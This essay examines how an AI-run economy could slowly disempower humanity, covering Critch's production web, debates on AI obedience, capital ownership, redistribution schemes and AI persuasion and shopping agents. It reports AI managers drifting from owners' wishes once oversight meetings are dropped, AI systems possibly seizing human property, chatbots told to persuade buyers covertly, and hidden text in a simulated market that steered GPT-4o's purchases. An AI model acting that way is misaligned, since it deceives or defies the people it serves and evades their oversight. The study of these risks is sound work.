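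Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going. When one company refuses to automate, another takes its business, so fixing or closing a single company would not stop the process. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make individual AI systems safer.

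The story shows how a disaster could happen without anyone planning it, but it assumes that companies nearly always take the most efficient option. One reader who considered the post among the most important on AI risk found that assumption unconvincing. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against those that automate. Either would delay automation and give governments more time to act, but neither would remove the advantage of automating.

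### A 50 per cent forecast

In October 2024, Critch put the chance that humanity would die out in roughly this way at 50 per cent. In his scenario, people survive the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, but gradually hand over control of the Earth to it and die from pollution, the exhaustion of resources or armed conflict. He thought the decisive changes would most likely come between 2030 and 2040, and the last people would die between 2040 and 2050. He gave a separate 35 per cent chance to extinction after people lost control of one of the first AGI systems, which left a 15 per cent chance of survival.

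Critch expected 1 to 10 per cent of people to accept machines replacing humanity, and expected these people to gain power as automation advanced. He had talked to hundreds of colleagues, and thought that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, already accepted this. As a remedy, he proposed favouring industries that serve people, such as healthcare.

The forecast is one person's judgement rather than the result of a model or survey. Conversations with AI developers are also weak evidence of what voters, investors and governments would tolerate once the danger was visible. In the discussion of his 2021 post, Critch had estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction this century by a similar path.

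### Would an obedient company stop paying its owners?

The most detailed objection to the production web came from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want. In the comments on the 2021 post, he asked why any company would aim for maximum production if its AI managers did what its shareholders wanted. Competition would also lead an obedient company to automate, trade with other automated companies and reinvest most of its profits, but it would not determine what the owners eventually did with the proceeds. If food and oxygen became scarce, the shareholders would want those above all, and their company would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

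Critch answered that obedience is a matter of degree and that competition would gradually weaken it. At first, a company's board might meet regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies keep the meetings, but no board wants its company to be the only one that does.

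Christiano saw that as simply a disobedient AI system. If it satisfies its owners from day to day while drifting away from what they really want, it has the fault that alignment research is meant to prevent. He argued that the story depends on this fault, and that competition between obedient companies would not produce the same ending. He did not claim that the fault would be easy to prevent.

They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to care about people. Critch accepted that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but he thought that companies that didn't care about people could gain a decisive lead early on. Christiano replied that the lead would grow very slowly. He estimated that if investors on average save 99 per cent of their income and one person saves 95 per cent, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy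 grew 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same return, the fall is closer to a third. Either way, the person would be thousands of times richer than at the start.

Critch suggested that companies devoted to production would also cooperate easily, because they would share a simple goal. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that gave its know-how to a Chinese competitor to raise the two countries' combined output would lose money and shrink. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies that obeyed their shareholders would make that deal too, so the deal gives no advantage to companies that ignore people.

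The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether AI managers will keep doing what the owners want once the owners can no longer check their decisions. If they do, a production web is a very long supply chain that ends with people, and its owners can slow its growth whenever they want to consume more. Otherwise, the firms that pay out least to people will tend to grow fastest, as in von Neumann's model, and small differences could matter a great deal over enough time.

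Obedience in this sense has to mean more than raising the share price. Another commenter noted that a company can become more valuable by poisoning the place where its shareholders live. Alexander had similarly warned in 2016 that a program told to maximise shareholder value might not try to keep the shareholders alive.

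## Would human ownership of capital keep the economy serving humans?

If people owned the machines, they could live on the returns, and firms would still have to please them. The argument has four steps:

1. People own the capital, including the AI systems.
2. AI makes this capital enormously productive, and the returns go to its owners.
3. The owners spend their returns on things they want.
4. Firms therefore keep making what people want, even if nobody has a job.

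Suppose a retired bus driver owns 100,000 dollars of shares in robot companies that return 20 per cent a year. She receives 20,000 dollars, spends 5,000 on food, heating and a holiday, and reinvests the rest. Farmers, power companies and hotels compete for that 5,000 just as they once competed for her wages, although machines now do all their work.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists assumptions that economists often leave unstated when they reason this way. They assume that people will remain the main holders of capital, that people will still invest sensibly when AI systems understand the markets far better than they do, and that everyone, including the AI systems, will keep respecting property rights.

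### Most people own very little capital

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes how unequal ownership already is. It uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

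Ownership of companies is even more unequal. The richest 1 per cent of households hold 54 per cent of the public stock that households own, and the poorest half hold 1 per cent. Housing makes up about half of the wealth of the poorest half, and a modest house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Many of the fastest-growing firms are private, so small investors cannot buy into them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

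If people's only income came from shares, the welfare of the poorest half of Americans would carry about 1 per cent of the weight in the market. The economy would serve its human owners, who would be a small part of humanity.

Trammell and Patel expect the gap between rich and poor to widen. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. The two expect nothing to correct the imbalance once robots can use the extra hammers.

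They estimate that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Differences in saving and returns would push it higher. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, giving underused workers better equipment. Their incomes relative to those of rich countries would depend mostly on how much capital they started with.

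Mowshowitz accepts that inequality would grow if the unstated assumptions held, but doubts that it would matter much in itself. He would take a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. In an economy that rich, a very small tax could support everybody. He concedes that people without capital would die if nobody gave them anything, and that great fortunes can buy political power.

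### Why landowners lost out to industrialists

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that even the rich would keep their position. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, so landowners seemed well placed to profit. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor figures, in many countries without violence.

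Part of his explanation is that the form of capital changed. Farmland gave a steady return, while factories were riskier but earned more and could expand much faster. People who began with little money built one factory, reinvested the profits and overtook the landowners. AI may likewise create kinds of capital that today's owners do not hold.

Millidge argues that buying a little of everything through an index fund is a limited precaution, because these funds mostly follow large, established companies, whereas new companies produce most of the growth during an upheaval. Nobody can buy into every startup, and one that needs little outside money can grow large while its founders keep most of the shares.

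Owners also lose relative wealth when they cannot tell what their property is worth to someone else. A feudal landlord knew roughly what each field would yield and could take nearly all the surplus as rent. He did not know what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so he charged too little rent and the mill owner kept the difference. Human investors would be in the same position if AI systems understood the new industries better than the investors did.

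These losses compound. If the original owners lose 1 per cent of their share in each round of investment, they have about half of it left after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners today probably keep less than half of the new value. If the original owners lost half of their share in each round, they would have less than 1 per cent of it left after seven rounds.

Finally, owning a company is different from running it. Shareholders who spread their money across hundreds of firms have little reason to study any of them, while managers know the business and control it day to day. AI managers would be faster and better informed than any human board. People could therefore lose practical control of companies long before they lost their shares.

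One weakness of the comparison is that the industrialists who overtook the landowners could own property and wanted to be rich. If every mill owner had been a landowner's loyal servant, the aristocracy would have kept the profits. Trammell and Patel expect a similar outcome in an automated economy. At present, founders and early employees build many of the largest new fortunes, which limits how far inherited wealth can dominate. If entrepreneurs were themselves capital that somebody owns and passes on, fortunes would change hands less.

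This disagreement, like the one between Critch and Christiano, therefore depends on whether AI managers would stay obedient. Millidge sees little direct profit in building AI systems with their own long-term aims, but he expects some to appear anyway through mistakes, malice or a gradual extension of their freedom to act. He argues that to keep control, people would have to prevent AI populations from emerging that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs.

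He thinks almost everyone could become far richer even as humanity's share of the economy shrank towards zero. A moderately rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago.

### How 1 per cent becomes half

A small example illustrates the difference between people's share of capital and their standard of living. Suppose all capital returns 20 per cent a year. People hold 99 per cent of it and, like the bus driver, spend 5 per cent of their wealth each year, so their wealth grows by 15 per cent. Funds that AI systems control, whoever owns them on paper, hold the other 1 per cent. These funds spend 1 per cent of their wealth each year and grow by 19 per cent.

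The two holdings are equal after *t* years, when

99 × 1.15ᵗ = 1 × 1.19ᵗ

This gives *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.19 ÷ 1.15), or about 134 years.

| Years | Human share of wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 50 | 95% | About 1,080 times |
| 100 | 76% | About 1.2 million times |
| 134 | 50% | About 136 million times |
| 200 | 10% | About 1.4 trillion times |

Human wealth grows by 15 per cent every year, even in the years when people lose their majority share. They lose it because they spend more of what they earn than the other owners do, not because anyone cheats them or pays them a lower return.

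Small changes in spending or returns would shift the date a lot. If people spent 2 per cent of their wealth instead of 5, the two holdings would take about 545 years to become equal. If the funds earned 25 per cent while people still earned 20, they would take about 61 years.

In year 134, people would still do five-sixths of the spending, because they spend five times as large a share of their wealth as the funds do. But the funds would make 56 per cent of new investments. Shops would be full of things for people, while most new mines, factories and data centers would belong to owners with other goals, or with no goal except growth.

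No economy on Earth could grow by these amounts, and people's share of wealth begins to affect their welfare when growth reaches physical limits. The supply of robots and clothes can grow along with wealth, but the supply of land cannot. If people and funds each put the same fraction of their wealth into land, people would own 99 per cent of it at the start and 10 per cent after 200 years. They would be 1.4 trillion times richer but could afford less land, because its price would have risen faster than their wealth. Kulveit and colleagues' worst case, in which AI-run firms outbid people for basic resources, could come about in this way while human wealth was still growing.

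The example also weakens the assumption that owners spend their returns on themselves. Some will, but those who spend least will end up with the most. Trammell and Patel reach the same result for human families. In their model, nearly everything eventually belongs to the families who started out richest, saved most, took the degree of risk that maximises long-run growth, and bound their heirs to save and invest the same way.

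One remedy they suggest is a minimum rate of spending, like the 5 per cent of assets that US foundations must generally spend each year. If the funds in the example also had to spend 5 per cent, the shares would stay at 99 and 1 forever. Mowshowitz objects that nobody could define spending clearly enough, and that the richest owners might waste enormous amounts of resources just to comply.

### A share is a row in a database

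Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that owning something often means that a state or company keeps a database record with the owner's name in it. A shareholder with such a record receives her dividend only if somebody will make the company pay. That enforcer needs more force than the company, the ability to detect cheating, and the willingness to side with her. If AI systems came to run the registries, courts and police, her income would depend on what those systems did.

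Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who compares asserting an ownership claim against superintelligent AI to waving a crayoned card at the sea.

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) is more hopeful. He argues that someone choosing a country to retire to should care less about whether the inhabitants share her values than about whether they will respect her property. Humans living among far more capable robots could be in the same position. If the robots settled disputes among themselves under the same law that protected people, breaking it would harm them too, and a modest human income could buy a comfortable life in a very rich world. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he notes that everyone else could agree to take retirees' property today, but they do not.

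Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* explains why AI systems might continue to refrain from seizing human property, using Alaska as an analogy. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, take it all and easily win the resulting war. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of concern for Alaskans, but mainly because nobody's property would feel safe afterwards. People stop working and investing when they fear their own property will be taken next. He cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade, and the economy collapsed.

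AI systems could reason in the same way about taking human property, provided that they had property of their own to lose, which the law does not now give them. Assadi says the protection would fail in three cases:

- A single AI system becomes so powerful that it needs no trading partners.
- AI systems coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules.
- They settle on a rule that protects only AI systems.

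He cites Tasmania as a historical warning. British settlers there met a people with far simpler technology and no authorities to negotiate with, and destroyed their society. He considers a gradual arrival of AI much safer, because AI systems would develop under existing law and come to depend on it. He puts the chance of a sudden leap, in which AI software rapidly improves itself, at 5 to 10 per cent.

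The comparison with Alaska is generous because Alaskans vote, work, serve in the army and have relatives in other states, while people in a fully automated economy might have few such ties to the systems that could rob them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that law protects the weak as long as a majority, weighted by power, stays committed to it. That commitment could survive the arrival of AI if it comes from the institution itself, but might not if it comes from human traits such as empathy and conformity. Mowshowitz adds that powerful groups have often seized the wealth of weaker ones while continuing to respect property among themselves.

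The share of output that humans claim also matters. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Patel compares people to pensioners. He estimates that an American with a six-figure salary gives up about a fifth of it to support the old. Hardly anyone would do so voluntarily, but paying is easier than breaking the law or emigrating. If the rate were 99 per cent, many would leave. AI systems that reasoned similarly might let people take a small share of output but resist if they claimed nearly all of it. In that case, stable law would protect people's comfort more than their control of the economy.

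### Taxing owners who can leave

Even if property rights were secure, most people would have little, so someone would have to redistribute the returns on capital. Trammell and Patel think a tax on capital that rises with wealth, preferably worldwide, would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Such a tax would be easier to justify than today's taxes, because the state would no longer need to reward hard work. But it would slow growth more than a capital tax does now, because growth would come from saving.

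Such a tax would also be hard to collect. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. The low-tax country would hold twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a return of 5 per cent a year, but in less than a year at 100 per cent. Robot factories would not need a local workforce, so investors could build them almost anywhere.

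Land cannot be moved to avoid a tax, but Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of income at no more than about 5 per cent, which limits what taxing them could raise. The economist Tom Holden suggested a consumption tax instead, because it does not discourage saving. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) points out that such a tax works less well if AI systems use much of the output for purposes other than human consumption. In the 134-year example, people would pay most of a consumption tax and the funds would pay almost none.

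### Cash, services or shares

Governments could pass the money on in several ways. *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an analysis by Trammell and Ho (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, compares the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives citizens.

| Scheme | Who holds the asset | Who can stop the payment | Can the recipient sell or lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income: regular cash for everyone | Mostly private owners, whom the state taxes | The government | There is no asset to sell, but people could borrow against future payments unless the law forbids it |
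| Universal basic services: free essentials, such as food and housing | Private owners or the state | The government | There is nothing to sell, but a cut leaves people without the service |
| Sovereign wealth fund: the state owns shares and distributes the dividends | The state | The government, or companies that pay no dividends | Citizens have no shares of their own to sell |
| Universal basic capital: everyone receives shares | Each citizen | Companies that pay no dividends, or a state that seizes the shares | Yes, unless the law restricts sales, and the shares can lose value |

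Shareholders have a clear advantage over tax collectors because they are still owed dividends if a company moves abroad. They can also vote on what the company does. Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme version of this idea, in which each citizen receives some equipment with a switch to shut it down. People could then stop production, as strikers do now. Trammell and Ho acknowledge the immense risks and offer the idea mainly as an illustration.

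Cash payments may be more secure than they seem. Rich countries already support elderly, disabled and destitute people whose work earns little, and Trammell and Ho see no fundamental reason they couldn't continue, although that depends on lasting political will. People could also use the cash to buy shares. A government might still prefer to hand out shares because many people would save too little, because widespread ownership protects everyone from a powerful few, or because one large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

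Broad ownership of capital depends on whether people may sell their shares. A family with a large medical bill might sell, and the likely buyer is somebody who is already rich. Enough such sales would concentrate ownership again, so Growiec and colleagues argue that citizens must not be able to transfer or accumulate their basic capital. Providing services instead avoids this danger but gives people less choice. A fixed basic income would fall behind as the economy grows. At 20 per cent annual growth, its share of output would shrink to about a sixth of the original level in ten years. Growiec and colleagues find that the payment would have to be tied to income from capital to keep working, which owners would have a reason to lobby against.

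Growiec and colleagues also assess a proposal by Larsen and colleagues (2026) for governments to sell a limited number of permits to build robots and computing hardware, and pay the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would find it harder to avoid paying because they would have to buy the permits before building anything. Growiec and colleagues find that taxes on the use of AI software would bring in a shrinking share of income, because software would be plentiful and hardware scarce.

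Public ownership became a political proposal in 2026. US senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own half of the large AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund (Hale, 2026, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*). *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that most Americans agreed that AI firms should hand over half their stock. In Britain, member of parliament Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

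Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, values Sanders's fund at seven trillion dollars, but objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind funds such as Norway's. That is about 20,000 dollars for each American. If the fund earned 20 per cent and paid out 5 per cent of its value each year, everyone would receive about 1,000 dollars in the first year and 17,000 dollars twenty years later. Those returns are far from certain. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a state fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

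Millidge's objection about index funds also applies to a public stake in today's leading companies. If new firms replaced those companies, as industrialists replaced landowners, the public would own half of the companies that had lost out. To avoid this, a public fund would have to keep acquiring shares in new companies. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues discuss would require every large firm to give the fund part of its stock, with contributions based on domestic sales so that firms couldn't reduce them by moving abroad.

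All these schemes divide up what people own or can tax. Growiec and colleagues also consider an economy in which AI systems respect human property but accumulate their own capital alongside people. Inequality among humans might even fall in that economy, but the human share of it would gradually shrink towards zero. In the earlier example, dividing human wealth equally after 200 years would give each person an equal part of the 10 per cent that humans held.

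## Do purchases still show what people want when AI shapes or makes them?

Money gives people influence over an economy only if their spending reflects what they want. Consumer sovereignty is both a value judgement and a factual claim that buyers' choices steer production. If a town's households switch from white bread to rye, bakers run short of rye, its price rises, and they bake more because it has become more profitable, without anyone having to tell them what the town wants.

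The bakers learn only that people paid for rye. Their sales are a guide to the townspeople's welfare if people switched to rye for their own reasons, such as liking the taste. AI could break that link in three ways. It could persuade people to buy things. It could buy things for them but make mistakes or serve somebody else. Over time, people could also come to want whatever an AI-run economy supplies cheaply. Sales might look strong in all three cases.

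### How a seller can profit by spoiling a taste

Suppose Maria drinks free tap water with her lunch and values it at 6 dollars. A bottle of flavoured water would be worth 7 dollars to her, but it costs 3, so she would gain only 4 dollars from buying it.

The company that makes the bottles also runs a chat assistant that Maria enjoys talking to. For weeks, the assistant truthfully mentions chlorine and old pipes. Maria starts to notice the taste of her tap water. It is soon worth only 1 dollar to her, and she buys a bottle every day. Each bottle costs the company 2 dollars to make.

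| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's benefit from tap water | $6 | $1 |
| Maria's benefit from a bottle, minus its price | $4 | $4 |
| What she drinks | Tap water | Bottle |
| Her actual benefit | $6 | $4 |
| The company's profit | $0 | $1 |

Every purchase is voluntary, and each leaves Maria 3 dollars better off than drinking tap water now would. An economist who saw only the sales would count a gain of 4 dollars a bottle, 3 for Maria and 1 for the company. But compared with before the campaign, Maria is 2 dollars a day worse off and the company is 1 dollar a day better off. The result is not even Pareto efficient, since both would have been better off if Maria had paid the company 1.50 dollars a day not to run the campaign.

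A change of taste can also benefit people. If the assistant had taught Maria to enjoy the bottled water so much that it was worth 12 dollars to her, she would gain 9 dollars a day instead of 6. In real life nobody sees these numbers, and Maria can judge only by her new taste.

### The first welfare theorem with AI buyers and persuaders

Perrier's revision of the first welfare theorem covers purchases that AI shapes or makes. The classical theorem takes people's wants as given and assumes that whoever chooses a purchase is also the one whose welfare it affects. The revised version starts with a list of those whose welfare counts, which is settled before trading and always includes humans. An AI system may also be on the list, or it may be a tool or a "delegate" that chooses for somebody else. In this version, welfare depends on goods, on rights that protect a person's autonomy, and on institutions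 such as liability law.

The market outcome is then efficient for everyone on the list if the classical conditions hold along with four others:

- Every right that affects welfare has a price, a fixed allocation or legal protection.
- Each delegate chooses what is best for the person it represents, or a charge for its errors corrects its choices.
- Nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or wants without paying compensation or facing regulation.
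- Prices reflect an item's quality and origin, and who is liable for it.

The classical proof still works under these conditions. The revised theorem reduces to the original if all AI systems are tools and people's rights and wants are fixed.

The second condition matters because a delegate separates the chooser from the person whose welfare counts. Suppose an AI agent can buy its owner one of two heaters. The first would give her 10 units of welfare and the second 7, but the agent has learned her tastes imperfectly and scores them at 8 and 9. It buys the second, which costs her 3 units. Perrier derives a limit on such losses:

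welfare lost ≤ (error on the item chosen) − (error on the best item)

Here an error is the agent's score minus the owner's true welfare. The agent overrates the second heater by 2 and underrates the first by 2, so the loss could not have exceeded 4. Small errors therefore cause small losses on each purchase. The formula works only if scores and welfare are on the same scale, and in practice nobody can observe the owner's welfare directly.

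The third condition excludes what Perrier calls an autonomy externality, an effect on someone's welfare that passes through their attention, beliefs or wants and that no price or rule takes into account. With an ordinary externality such as factory smoke, the neighbour still wants clean air, so a regulator can roughly measure the harm by what she would pay for it. Maria, however, is a party to every sale, and the campaign has changed the wants that would be used to measure her loss, so if asked today she would say she is glad she can buy the bottles.

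Perrier suggests the standard remedies of taxes, liability and regulation. A tax would be hard to set because it should equal the harm done, and the victim's own spending hides that harm.

One objection is that economists already know about disloyal agents, externalities and hidden defects. Perrier agrees but argues that AI makes these problems much more common once delegates are cheap and companies can engineer people's wants. The theorem shows only that the usual guarantee of efficiency no longer applies to a market with manipulation, not that such a market is inefficient. Experiments are needed to measure how large the problem is.

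### How easily AI persuades buyers

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Some readers used a search engine, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time.

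| Form of promotion | Readers who chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranks them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

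Readers who noticed no promotion scored zero for accuracy. The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

It is less clear that the readers were worse off. The researchers offered each of them a dollar in place of the book, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books had sponsors, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites this result and cautions against treating a buyer's choice of product as a measure of their welfare.

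But the experiment is a problem for consumer sovereignty even if no reader lost anything. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so the extra sales did not show which books people would have chosen for themselves. Publishers who responded to those sales would print more of whatever the chatbots promoted.

AI can also influence beliefs and values, which shape many purchases at once. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give people false beliefs or value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. For instance, someone who cares about a forest might ask an AI to write a public comment on plans to clear it, then submit a text that misstates her view.

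One Claude model screened out some conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test set, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those on software.

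Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018 per cent, they had taken an action that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures probably understate the harm, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

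In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues accept that this may partly reflect a real wish to defer to someone else. Even so, a company that used approval ratings to improve its assistant could give users more of what some of them later regret.

### The purchasing agents of late 2026

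Until recently, AI mostly advised buyers. Meta's agent Muse can now browse, choose and pay on a shopper's behalf, according to Sataua (2026) in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reports that Muse had reached the top of Apple's App Store by September 2026. OpenAI unveiled rival agents, called Dots, the same month. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that each Dot has its own computer in the cloud. Both products had launched in Britain by early December.

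Retailers are divided over AI shopping agents. Walmart lets its customers use Muse to find deals (PYMNTS, *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday*, 2026), while Mousicos suggests in *Agentic AI* (2026) that other shops may not want agents on their sites. Visits to US retail sites through AI services rose by 91 per cent in a year, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026).

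Agents still place few orders. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026) puts their share at 0.4 per cent, which is much higher than Manic's estimate. Muse alone placed 53 per cent of the agents' orders in the latest week of Huxiu's figures, which come from Forter's network of merchants. If agents became the normal way to shop, one or two companies could therefore influence much of what people buy.

*OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that both companies' agents can also read users' emails, logins and calendars. This access helps an agent choose well, but it would also help anyone who wanted to influence the choice. Meta earns most of its money from advertisers, and advertisers are uncertain how agents will treat marketing material, according to The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026).

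### Experiments with AI buyers and sellers

Even a loyal agent can buy badly. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for businesses. In the larger version, there were 300 restaurants and 100 customers, each of whom wanted certain dishes and amenities, such as outdoor seating. A meal was worth twice the average price of the dishes to the customer if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The agent's job was to find a meal that met them all at the lowest price.

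When the search tool gave them the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total benefit possible for customers. With an ordinary search tool, several models still did better than a buyer who knew every menu and price but none of the amenities.

The agents served customers worse when searches returned more results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. This may be partly because the agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time. So a restaurant could gain more by answering quickly than by cooking better or charging less.

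Some restaurants in the experiment also cheated, using fake awards or hidden text that instructed agents to choose them. These tricks almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the hidden instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the restaurant that used them.

Today's models are much stronger than these, so the rates are out of date, but some of the weaknesses persist. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit published in October, found that agents chose the first option in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 per cent when sellers' cues had little effect. A claim of authority swayed GPT-4o, one of the older models in the audit, about as much as a 20 per cent difference in price.

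In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each an agent with 100 dollars to spend. The agents then bargained over real goods without human help. They struck 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, including one in which an agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

The researchers also ran parallel markets that randomly gave each person's agent either a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in another, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

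The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading second-hand goods, so the gap may be a different size in other markets. It is more worrying that they didn't notice the gap. Competition improves bread because people stop buying from bad bakers, but people have no reason to leave a weak or disloyal agent if its deals seem fair.

### How faithful agents could strengthen consumers

Human shoppers are a low standard for judging AI agents. They get tired, skip the small print and overpay because bargaining is awkward. A faithful agent could read every contract and, as Bansal and colleagues point out, ask every business about options its website doesn't list. It could also warn its owner about misleading claims.

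AI agents could save buyers a lot of money just by comparing prices. Suppose 200 insurers offer the same cover at prices spread evenly between 500 and 1,500 dollars. A person who checks three at random and buys the cheapest will pay 750 dollars on average, while an agent that checks all 200 will pay about 505. If most buyers had such agents, the expensive insurers would have to cut their prices or close.

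Some evidence supports this case. In the October audit, GPT-4o almost never chose a pair of headphones that cost 10 per cent more than an identical pair. In Project Deal, 46 per cent of participants said they would pay for a similar service. Many had gained from trade by selling things they would otherwise have left in a cupboard.

Sellers would respond, however. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) concludes that handing a purchase to AI removes a distortion in how people compare products, but that consumers' benefit depends on how firms then adjust their prices. An insurer that could infer a customer's budget from her agent's messages might charge her nearly all of it.

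Faithful agents would therefore help most with errors and weak bargaining, provided their makers earn more when customers benefit than when advertisers do. They could also screen out a campaign like the one aimed at Maria, but once her taste had changed, even a perfectly faithful agent would order the bottles.

### Wanting what is cheap to supply

Tastes can also change without anyone trying to change them. AI-run firms may be able to supply entertainment and conversation for almost nothing while land and human company become more expensive. Suppose an hour with an AI companion costs 10 cents and a place to meet friends costs 10 dollars an hour. People with little money will spend more time with the companion and get used to it, and firms will work on improving what sells. Children who grow up this way may never much want to meet friends in person.

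People have always learned to like what was available, and somebody who cannot afford a garden may be happier not wanting one. Biology also limits how far people's wants can drift, because no upbringing makes them content to be hungry or ill. But satisfied customers would no longer be good evidence that the economy is aligned with human welfare, because they might have good lives or might only have learned to expect little.

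### Are people like five-year-olds?

Jan Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents. The child has her own wants, but her parents can usually change them. Sometimes they use pressure or tricks, but often they only need to point out a consequence or show her something new. She will probably take on their religion and their feelings about their country. She also understands so little of the world that adults could easily exploit her, so the law gives children special protection. Kulveit suggests that adults may similarly need strong legal protection of their minds against some kinds of interference, but he is unsure it would work. If adults do need such protection, economists could no longer start from the liberal assumption that adults are the best judges of their own interests.

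A liberal would object that children grow up and most parents love them. Guardians of adults would have lasting power to decide which wants are genuine, and in an AI-run economy they might rely on AI to decide. Sharma and colleagues share part of this concern, arguing that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs risks disempowering them, however good its intentions.

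The law could limit how companies influence people without ruling on what people should want, just as liberal societies restrict gambling and addictive drugs but leave most choices to adults. The mildest such limit, requiring labels on paid promotion, looks too weak, since more than half of the readers who were given labels and a warning still chose a sponsored book. A stricter rule could forbid sellers from running the assistants that advise their customers. This would have stopped the flavoured-water company while leaving Maria free to choose what to drink.

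## Can democratic government hold an AI-run economy to human welfare?

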